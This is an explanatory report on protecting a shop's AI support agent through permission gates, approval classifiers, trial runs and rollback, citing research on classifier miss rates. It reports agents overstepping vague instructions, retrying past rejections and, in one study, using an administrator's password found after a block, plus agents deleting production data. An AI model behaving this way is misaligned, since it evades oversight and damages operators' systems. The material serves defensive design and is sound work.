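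**Some agents keep retrying after a rejection.** On one airline task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly got the same rejection and failed all five runs. Winston and colleagues allow three new attempts after a rejection, then return control to the user. The shop could similarly pass an email to its staff after the third rejection.

The wording of a rejection can also affect what the agent does next. Progent's default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments", which is fine if every way of carrying out the action is checked. Otherwise, it encourages the agent to find an unchecked one. In the database tests by Kaya and colleagues, some agents whose changes were rejected then used an administrator's password they had come across. A safer message for the shop would be: "The most you can refund on this order is €20. If the customer asks for more, pass the email to a manager."

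## Having a person or a classifier approve actions

Some calls depend on judgements a gate can't make, such as whether a manager who wrote "clear out the old carts" meant all 3,000 of them. Most agent products either ask the user to approve the call before it runs or use a classifier, here a second language model that reads the proposed call and allows or blocks it.

### How often agents overstep unclear instructions

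In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. They built 69 kinds of task from routine software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The correct action is the same in every version of a task, but the versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or a shared live system.

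The agents ran in containers, and nobody approved their calls. A program then compared the system's state before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed anything other than the intended object, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. A run with either fault counted as a violation.

The researchers tested five combinations of model and agent program. Their headline violation rate of 55.8–67.8% covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The rate was 27.0–46.3% when runs in which the agent asked a question or stopped are included.

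Vague targets caused most of the errors. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were entirely correct when the instruction named one exact object, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. The stakes barely affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

Some agents asked for clarification much more often than others. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program, but in 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. An operator can therefore get more questions and fewer guesses from the same model by running it in a different program.

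These rates don't predict how often the shop's agent would overstep, because the instructions were deliberately vague and none of the models was a leading one. The effect of naming the target is more useful. If a customer with three open orders writes "please cancel my order", the agent should ask which one she means, and the cancellation tool should require an order number.

### Approval fatigue

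Claude Code used to ask its users before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. (They may also reject a plan because they want different work done.)

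People who see too many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Many also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

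The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Requiring approval from a tired person as well as the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only slightly, from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model rated the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

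These results favour the classifier, but the company was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so a mistake had no consequences for them. A developer protecting her own database would presumably read more carefully, but she would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article, agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts. He points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's results on attacks.

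### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the mode that uses this classifier auto mode. Anthropic's documentation gives it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan in recent versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles a call:

1. Calls that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review. So do edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review those through version control.
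2. The classifier reviews most other calls. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might argue for a bad call. It doesn't receive tool results either, because those may contain an attacker's text.
3. The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, it considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
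4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. An unattended run ends instead.

The second look makes the mode much less annoying but somewhat less safe. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's staff. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because that sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%.

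In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The shop could have the same problem with customer 4182, whose request to delete all her data looks like consent to delete her invoices.

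The results against attackers are better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to steer Claude through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's improvements to the classifier reduced the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

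*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI has for Codex. It reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions, and the company warns that it does not guarantee security.

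### Why an independent test found 81% missed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much less favourable test of auto mode. The test gave Claude Code 128 ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. In each case, the objects the agent was allowed to change were next to similar ones it wasn't allowed to change.

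The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something it shouldn't have touched. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%), including 51 edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't review. The classifier reviewed the other 91 of the 142 and missed 64 (70.3%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes.

The miss rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different kinds of harmful action:

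| Harmful actions in the test | How the testers chose them | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands | The command is dangerous on its face | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic's staff had denied them or someone flagged them later | 17% |
| 142 changes after ambiguous requests | The requests left the permitted targets unclear | 81% |

A command that cancels a colleague's job is harder to recognize as harmful than one that wipes a disk, because it differs from a command that cancels the user's own job only in the job's name. *Measuring the Permission Gate* warns that its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are so different. The shop can't tell from either figure how many harmful calls a classifier would miss on its own data.

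Newer products still do badly on these tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on recent versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that they could tell permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

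### Telling the approver the rules

Yang and colleagues also found that the main cause was unstated rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor earlier tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. A careful person reading the same request might have approved the deletion.

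The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions missed, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help in the same way. The number of misses stayed about the same for Qwen Code and rose slightly for Codex. Claude Code had fewer misses, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever it reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

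The approver also needs the facts a rule applies to. In a common test with nine models, the average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the models could also read earlier tool results. Stating the rules cut it to 9%, and adding the tool results then cut it to 2%. But giving the approver tool results conflicts with Anthropic's decision to hide them from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions. The shop can avoid most of this conflict by having its own program look up a few fields, such as an order's owner and price, and pass only those to the approver.

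Even an approver given the rule and the facts may decide that a small breach doesn't matter. In one run, Codex's checker gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation but still approved 16 of them, nearly always for a reason such as the action being reversible or small. Such reasons are sensible for judging risk, but relying on them is a poor way to enforce a retention period, so the shop's retention rule should stay in the database.

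Clear rules also improved the agents' behaviour. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that agents seldom break a rule in the user's request. These results are probably the best case, however, because the researchers took each scope statement from the benchmark's answers, and a manager who writes the rules from memory will leave some out.

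### Running the command before approving it

Sometimes the request and the rules are clear but the command hides what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to run a database migration, a planned change to a database's structure, with the command `make migrate`. The agent proposes exactly that command. But the project's migration code also deletes three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the tables were gone. (The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier.)

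Their remedy, a system called Caper, lets the approver see what a command did before its effects become final:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records the system calls and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and output. The typical report is under 1 KB, compared with about 60 KB for the full record.
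4. A separate model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

For `make migrate`, the report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command because nothing in the task justified losing data. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, and the tables survived.

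Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so any approver that blocked a twin was wrong:

| Set-up | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
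| The same approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approver prevented most of the harm, but only by blocking many actions, including most of the harmless twins. Giving it a model's prediction of the effects helped it prevent more harm but not recognise more of the twins. Only the observed effects helped it do both.

On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. Caper had no advantage over auto mode in data destruction, the category that matters most to the shop. The harm rate there was 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Caper adds little overhead. A decision typically takes about three seconds, and the snapshot and tracing add half a second to an allowed command.

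### Live services can't be rolled back

Restoring a snapshot undoes only the changes inside the container. If a script issued a refund through a payment company during the trial run, the customer would still have the money after Caper restored the container. Caper therefore turns the network off, but then the refund script can't connect, and the report lists only an attempted connection to the payment company.

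Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder reply. The approver could then see that the script would refund €40 on order 70311. But the approver still couldn't see the effect, because the placeholder doesn't show that the shop has already refunded €40 on this order. The script might also process the placeholder as a real reply and then act differently than it would in live use.

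The migration example worked because the database was a file inside the container. The shop's database runs on another server, so the report would show the deletion of customer 4182's invoices as just another failed connection. The shop could run the script on a recent copy of the database and show the approver that it deletes twelve invoices. After approval, the script would have to run again on the live data, which may have changed by then.

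For live services, it is more reliable to use a preview from the service itself, such as the count that a two-step deletion API returns before a manager approves the deletion. If a service offers no preview, the approver has to rely on the request and whatever facts the shop's program can look up.

### One harmful call in 10,000

Even a low miss rate lets some harm through if the agent makes enough calls. Suppose one call in 10,000 is seriously harmful and the classifier misses 11% of those, as in Anthropic's study. The expected number that get through per 100,000 calls is:

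100,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.11 = 1.1

If the shop's agent makes 500 calls a day, it reaches 100,000 calls in 200 days. On average, about 1.1 harmful calls would get through in that time, or about two a year. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in those 200 days is 1 − e^(−1.1), or about 67%.

The rate of harmful calls and the miss rate are both uncertain. The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the shop would have to review a sample of its own agent's calls to estimate the real one. At the assumed rate, 100,000 calls would include 10 harmful ones. A miss rate of 17% would let 1.7 of them through, and a miss rate of 81% would let 8.1 through. If people reviewed every call as badly as the testers did, they would miss 8.6.

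The classifier would also block some harmless calls, about 400 per 100,000 at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%. It would stop only 8.9 harmful ones, so about one block in 46 would be justified. If a manager had to rule on every block, she would soon approve them out of habit. It therefore makes sense to let the agent look for another way first and to involve her only if it keeps getting blocked.

Two harmful calls a year would be tolerable if each was a mistaken €40 refund, but not if one could permanently delete the customer database. The shop should therefore stop the agent from using operations that could cause a loss that large, or make those operations reversible, and use approval to reduce the smaller losses that remain.

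### Which calls a person should approve

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and states in its documentation that auto mode doesn't replace review of sensitive operations. Users can write "ask" rules, which force a prompt for particular tools even in auto mode, and "deny" rules, which block a call in every mode.

Human review is most useful for calls that are expensive or hard to reverse and that no fixed rule can settle. If the database can check a rule, having a person check it only adds delay and a chance of error. If the shop never wants a call to happen, nobody should be able to approve it from a prompt.

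| Call by the shop's agent | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | The login's read permissions |
| Delete the current customer's saved cart | The row policy on carts |
| Refund €40 when €60 is left on the order | The refund gate |
| Refund €80 for goods that arrived damaged | A member of staff, who looks at the photo |
| Refund more than €100 | A manager |
| Delete many customers' carts at once | A manager, who sees the server's count |
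| Email every customer | A manager, who reads the message and the number of recipients |
| Delete an invoice from last year | The database, which always refuses |

With this list, staff see only the four unusual kinds of call, perhaps a few a day. Each request should describe the change in words they would use themselves, such as "Refund €180 to customer 4182 for order 70452, which cost €200". The shop's program should fill in those details from the database. A request worded like this could have warned someone at PocketOS that the agent was about to delete production data. If nobody answers within a set time, the call shouldn't run.

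Clear wording isn't enough, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the commands even though the danger was plain. To check whether its managers are still paying attention, the shop can occasionally send them an obviously wrong request, such as a €900 refund on a €60 order, and have the program discard it whatever they answer. If they approve it, they are probably getting too many requests.

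## Holding changes back and undoing them

No gate, classifier or manager catches every harmful call, so the shop also needs to limit the damage from those that get through. It can hold a change back until the whole task has passed a check, or keep what it needs to reverse the change later. Few agent systems do either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and carry memories between tasks, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes.

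### What the shop can undo and what it can't

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone or remedied. A reversible action has an exact inverse, which restores the earlier state. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but another action can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only an impractical one.

| Effect of the shop's agent | Kind | What the shop can do afterwards |
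|---|---|---|
| Deletes a cart that the shop has a copy of | Reversible | Put the rows back |
| Pays a refund by mistake | Compensable | Charge the customer again, if she agrees, and accept any fees |
| Sends an email with a wrong promise | Irreversible | Send a correction |
| Sends a customer's address to a stranger | Irreversible | Ask the stranger to delete it |

A copy of the old data isn't always enough to undo a change. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second condition when its agent deleted a volume, because only Railway could recover the data. A wrong price on the shop's website fails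 the third once a customer has ordered at that price.

A single call can also have several effects. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web request that starts background jobs, calls other services, writes files and changes a database. Restoring the database row would not undo the other effects.

A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a simple text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They also labelled 536 agent tools by reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 became stricter. The shop should therefore treat an operation as irreversible until someone has undone it in a test environment.

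### Database transactions

A database transaction groups statements so that they all take effect or none do. Other programs don't see the changes until the transaction commits, and a rollback discards them. Suppose a manager asks the agent to clear out old carts:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM saved_carts WHERE last_used < '2025-01-01';
-- The shop's program checks how many rows the database reports.
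ROLLBACK;  -- or COMMIT, if the number is acceptable
```

The shop's program has to control the connection, because a script that can send its own SQL can also send `COMMIT` before the check. Some tools commit automatically. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool for agents that committed each change before returning a result, so a later `ROLLBACK` did nothing.

Transactions also need to be short. The deleted rows stay locked until the transaction ends, so a customer who tries to change one of those carts has to wait. A long transaction also forces the database to keep old versions of rows that it would otherwise clean up. A transaction therefore works well for checking a row count in code, but waiting for a manager's approval could keep it open too long.

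### File snapshots and database branches

A snapshot preserves data as it was at one moment. Many systems create snapshots by copy-on-write, in which the snapshot initially shares its storage with the original and the system copies only the parts that later change. This saves time and space, but a snapshot on the same disk as the original is lost if that disk is lost.

Developers often rely on Git to undo changes, but it doesn't restore everything. Chen and colleagues ran 15 scripted trials in which an agent damaged a workspace and a program then tried to undo the damage and continue the task. Git's `restore` and `reset` commands left a median of 73 differences, because they ignore files that Git doesn't track, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding Git's `clean` command removed those files, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions.

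A database branch is a writable copy of a database as it was at a chosen moment. The agent can delete every cart in a branch without affecting customers. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on the database service Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these databases. Branches on Neon handled ordinary reads and writes with almost no slowdown, but Neon took 25 times as long as a rival, Dolt, to create a branch. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. The shop might create one branch a day, so it would hardly notice Neon's delay. A bigger drawback is that Neon can't merge a branch back into the original, so after a manager approves the result, the shop has to run the same changes again on live data.

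### Delaying emails and refunds

A snapshot can't recall an email, so the shop has to act before the email leaves. It can make each email a staged effect, which is a change or message held back until the task has passed its checks. The agent's `send_email` tool then only adds a row to an outbox table, and a separate program with the only login to the mail server sends the messages that are due:

```sql
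INSERT INTO outbox (customer_id, body, send_after)
VALUES (4182, 'Your refund is on its way.', now() + interval '10 minutes');
```

If the shop's program adds this row in the same transaction as the refund's `pending` entry, a rollback removes both. The tool should report that the message is queued, so that the agent doesn't tell the customer to look for an email that may never arrive. The ten-minute delay helps only if a person or program checks the queued messages before they go out. The mail program could, for instance, hold any message that contains another customer's address, and stop all sending if the agent queues more than 50 messages in that time.

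Some actions can wait until the facts they depend on are confirmed. *MemTX* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, blocks a refund call while the agent's conclusion that the customer is eligible is still provisional.

The unique keys that protect the shop from duplicate refunds work only if the payment company checks them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested lost replies on 12 workflows with two small Llama models, letting each service make its change and then dropping the reply. When the agent's program simply tried again, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate payment, message or other effect. Attaching a unique key to each request cut this only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 services checked the keys. Those three produced no duplicates. The shop should send the same refund request twice with the same key in the payment company's test environment and confirm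 that only one refund appears.

### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup is little help if the agent can delete it along with the data, as happened at PocketOS. The shop should keep its backups in a separate account, where a backup program logs in to the database with read-only access and copies the data. Then no credential on the agent's side works on the backups, even if the agent finds an administrator's password for the database. Write-once storage also protects against mistakes in the backup account itself.

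A replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, keeps the data available if a server fails. It doesn't replace a backup, because it normally copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

### How much data the shop can afford to lose

The shop has to decide how much recent data it can tolerate losing (the recovery point objective) and how long it can go without its database (the recovery time objective).

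Suppose the shop takes 400 orders an hour and a snapshot every hour. If the agent destroys the database just before the next snapshot, the shop loses

400 orders per hour × 1 hour = 400 orders.

If the deletion happens at a random moment between hourly snapshots, the average loss is 200 orders. A single failed snapshot would raise the maximum loss to 800, while taking snapshots every 15 minutes would reduce it to 100. PostgreSQL can reduce the loss further by archiving its log of changes, which an administrator can replay up to the moment before the deletion. If the log reaches safe storage every minute, about seven orders are at risk.

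These figures apply only if someone notices at once. Suppose the agent deletes a batch of orders at 10:20 and nobody notices until 13:20. Returning the whole database to its 10:00 snapshot would discard everything since then, or about 1,333 orders. It would be better to restore the snapshot next to the live database and copy back only the missing rows. The shop could then lose only the deleted orders that had arrived after 10:00, at most about 133.

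Recovery time depends on how fast the shop can copy data. At 60 megabits per second, a server copies about 27 GB an hour, so a 100 GB database would take nearly four hours. The shop also needs time to notice the problem, choose a backup and check the result.

### GitLab's empty backup bucket

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered in 2017 that most of its recovery plan didn't work. According to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer trying to repair the standby database late at night meant to empty the standby server's data directory but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

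Staff then went through the copies they expected to have:

| Copy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup on Amazon S3 | An empty bucket: the backup program was for an older PostgreSQL version and stopped with an error |
| Standby database | Already wiped as part of the repair |
| Cloud disk snapshots | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test environment | Almost 24 hours old |
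| Snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand | About six hours old |

GitLab avoided losing a whole day's data by luck, because the engineer had taken the last snapshot to test something else. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. At the shop's rate, six hours would be 2,400 orders.

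The backup program had reported its errors by email, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages. An alarm that goes off when the newest usable backup is too old would be more reliable, because it works even when the backup program can't report anything. GitLab found that nobody had tested the restore procedure because nobody was responsible for it. It later moved to hourly snapshots and planned to automate restore tests and assign an owner.

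No AI was involved, but an agent with the same access could have run the same command. The shop should rehearse a restore every month or so:

1. Restore the newest backup to a separate server that can't reach the payment company or the mail server. GitLab removed webhooks, which notify other systems automatically, from its test copies for the same reason.
2. Time the restore from the first step until someone can look up an order.
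3. Check the time of the newest order, and compare the number of customers, orders and invoices with the live database.

A real restore also requires importing the payment company's records before the agent restarts. Refunds that the shop paid after the snapshot will be missing from its `refunds` table, so the refund gate would otherwise let the agent pay them again. GitLab had a similar problem with ID numbers and skipped ahead by 100,000 in each series so that new records wouldn't reuse the numbers of lost ones.

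### How Cordon holds back a whole task

The shop can combine private copies, delayed sending and rollback by hand, but researchers have built systems that apply them to everything an agent does in a task. The most relevant is Cordon. Chen and colleagues argue that a mechanism can't distinguish two histories if it receives the same information about both, so they designed Cordon to give the final check much more of the history.

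In the researchers' outage example, where the agent reads a secret key in the logs before it prepares a chat message, Cordon works like this:

1. **Group the calls.** Cordon sits where the agent's program dispatches tool calls and assigns each call to a transaction for the task. The transaction can cover many turns and retries.
2. **Work on private copies.** When the agent writes its notes or deletes a file, the change goes into a private version of the workspace. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
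3. **Put outside effects in an outbox.** Cordon stores the chat message with its recipient, and doesn't send it yet.
4. **Record what led to what.** Each tool result gets an identifier. When the agent summarises the logs and uses the summary in the message, Cordon records the links from logs to summary to message. It builds this record as the calls happen and doesn't ask the model to explain itself afterwards.
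5. **Check the task.** Cordon compares the file changes, the waiting messages and the links between them with the user's request, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. Here it finds that a secret led to a message and asks whether the policy allows that recipient. If a person has to approve, the approval covers one action and one recipient for a limited time.
6. **Commit or abort.** A commit copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. An abort discards both.

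If Cordon crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person.

### The 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows from areas such as coding, customer support and office work. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, and adapted each defence to their test. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

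| Set-up | Violations stopped | Noticed too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Sandbox policies protected local boundaries, as designed. They failed when permitted steps combined to cause harm, such as when an agent read a secret it was allowed to read and then sent a message or uploaded data through a command.

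A sandbox can fail even without such a combination. In one workflow, the agent ran a clean-up command that would have deleted many files, all inside the workspace where it had permission to delete, so a sandbox would not have blocked it. Cordon collected the deletions first, found more than its policy allowed and aborted the task before any real files were deleted. The same approach could have helped the developer who lost 48,218 files to a clean-up script, if the script had run through Cordon.

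However, a much simpler mechanism than Cordon can count deletions, as the row limit on the shop's orders table does for a single statement. Cordon's record of which results led to which actions is more unusual, and the outage example requires it.

The perfect score should be read with caution because the same researchers built the system, wrote the workflows and adapted the competing defences. They chose risks that a check on the whole task should detect. They also tested only one existing defence per workflow, while a careful operator would combine several. The result is good evidence that the mechanism works on the cases it was designed for, but it doesn't show how many violations Cordon would stop at the shop.

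Cordon can also stop a violation by passing it to a person for approval. When the researchers ran the workflows with a setting that approved every request, Cordon produced 45 requests, an average of one per workflow. A tired manager could presumably approve requests that should be refused. Tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with this setting, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate on samples of ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks.

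Like Caper's snapshots, Cordon's private copies don't cover the shop's database, which runs on another server. If a script in the sandbox had its own database connection, its deletions would take effect at once. For Cordon to hold database changes in its outbox, the shop would have to offer them as separate tools. Chen and colleagues state that the guarantees cover only operations that go through Cordon and have effects it can observe.

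### Atomix and actions that need an answer

Putting every outside action in an outbox is awkward when the agent needs a real answer to continue. An agent that books a trip can't choose a rental car until it knows which flight it has. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes the flight and hotel bookings immediately, because it can cancel them, and holds back the confirmation email. If a later step fails, it cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email. The traveller may still have to pay the hotel's cancellation fee, and the hotel will have seen both the booking and its cancellation.

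The researchers ran 500 trials in which the task failed or became invalid, so the email should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate for completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return the agent to a saved state and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email labelled incorrectly | 300 |

Two older techniques also reached zero once the researchers had set them up for email, so the benefit comes from holding the message back, not from anything unique to Atomix. The last row shows that Atomix sends an email immediately if a developer mislabels it as reversible.

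Atomix and Cordon address different failures. Atomix prevents half-finished tasks and clashes between agents, but it doesn't check whether a completed task follows the organisation's rules unless a developer adds a check before the commit. Without that check, a refund that is too large would go through. Two other systems, described in *POLAR* (2026), rely entirely on undoing completed actions, so they can't recall a sent email. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. In STRATUS, an "undo agent" works back through a list of completed actions.

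Actions held back until the end of a task can still fail when they are released. If two of them are irreversible, the first may succeed and the second may fail. Ordinary web services offer no way to guarantee that either both happen or neither does, so the order matters. A shop should pay a refund before it emails the customer about it, because a missing email does less harm than an email announcing a refund that never arrives.

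Services could make it easier to hold back or undo an agent's changes. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each API response include the conditions for undoing the call, such as a deadline. For services that offer neither a trial run nor an undo, *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval before the call.

### Undoing one change without losing others

While an agent works on a private copy or a branch, customers and staff may change the data it relied on. Atomix aborts a waiting task if another task has since changed something the waiting task read. The agent then has to start again, which is inconvenient when data changes often but safer than overwriting someone else's work.

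Undoing a change later carries the same danger. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer edit it afterwards and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |
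| Merge the versions | Removed only the agent's edit | Left the file for a person |

The results were the same for all four files in the test. Restoring the whole file returned it to exactly its original state, so a check for that alone would have passed even though the restore erased a colleague's work.

The shop can apply the cautious method to its database. Suppose the agent changed the price of order 70311 from €60 to €600. This statement reverses the change only if the price is still €600:

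```sql
UPDATE orders SET price = 60
WHERE order_id = 70311 AND price = 600;
```

If a colleague has already corrected the price to €55, the database reports that it changed no rows, and someone should look at the order before doing anything else.

### Mistakes nobody notices in time

Deleting the whole database is obvious, but a subtler mistake, such as changing the delivery addresses of 40 customers who rarely order, could go unnoticed for weeks. If the shop kept only two days of hourly snapshots, every copy with the correct addresses would have expired by then.

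A year of hourly snapshots is 8,760 copies, so the usual compromise is to keep fewer copies as they get older. For example, 48 hourly, 30 daily and 12 monthly copies total 90 and reach back a year. The older copies are further apart, so the shop might recover an address from three weeks before the mistake and miss a correction the customer made in between.

Keeping backups for a long time also creates a privacy problem, because a monthly copy still contains the carts and marketing profiles of customers whose data the shop has since erased. The shop needs to set an expiry date for its backups and keep a list of erased customer numbers, so that it can erase their data again after a restore. It shouldn't lock a backup in write-once storage past that expiry date.

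A history table can undo the agent's changes more precisely than a snapshot can. A trigger can save the old version of each row that `support_agent` updates or deletes, along with the time and the task. If someone discovers the wrong addresses after six weeks, the shop can list every address the agent changed and reverse the bad changes one by one. The agent's login must not be able to change or delete the history, and the shop has to erase personal data from the history too.
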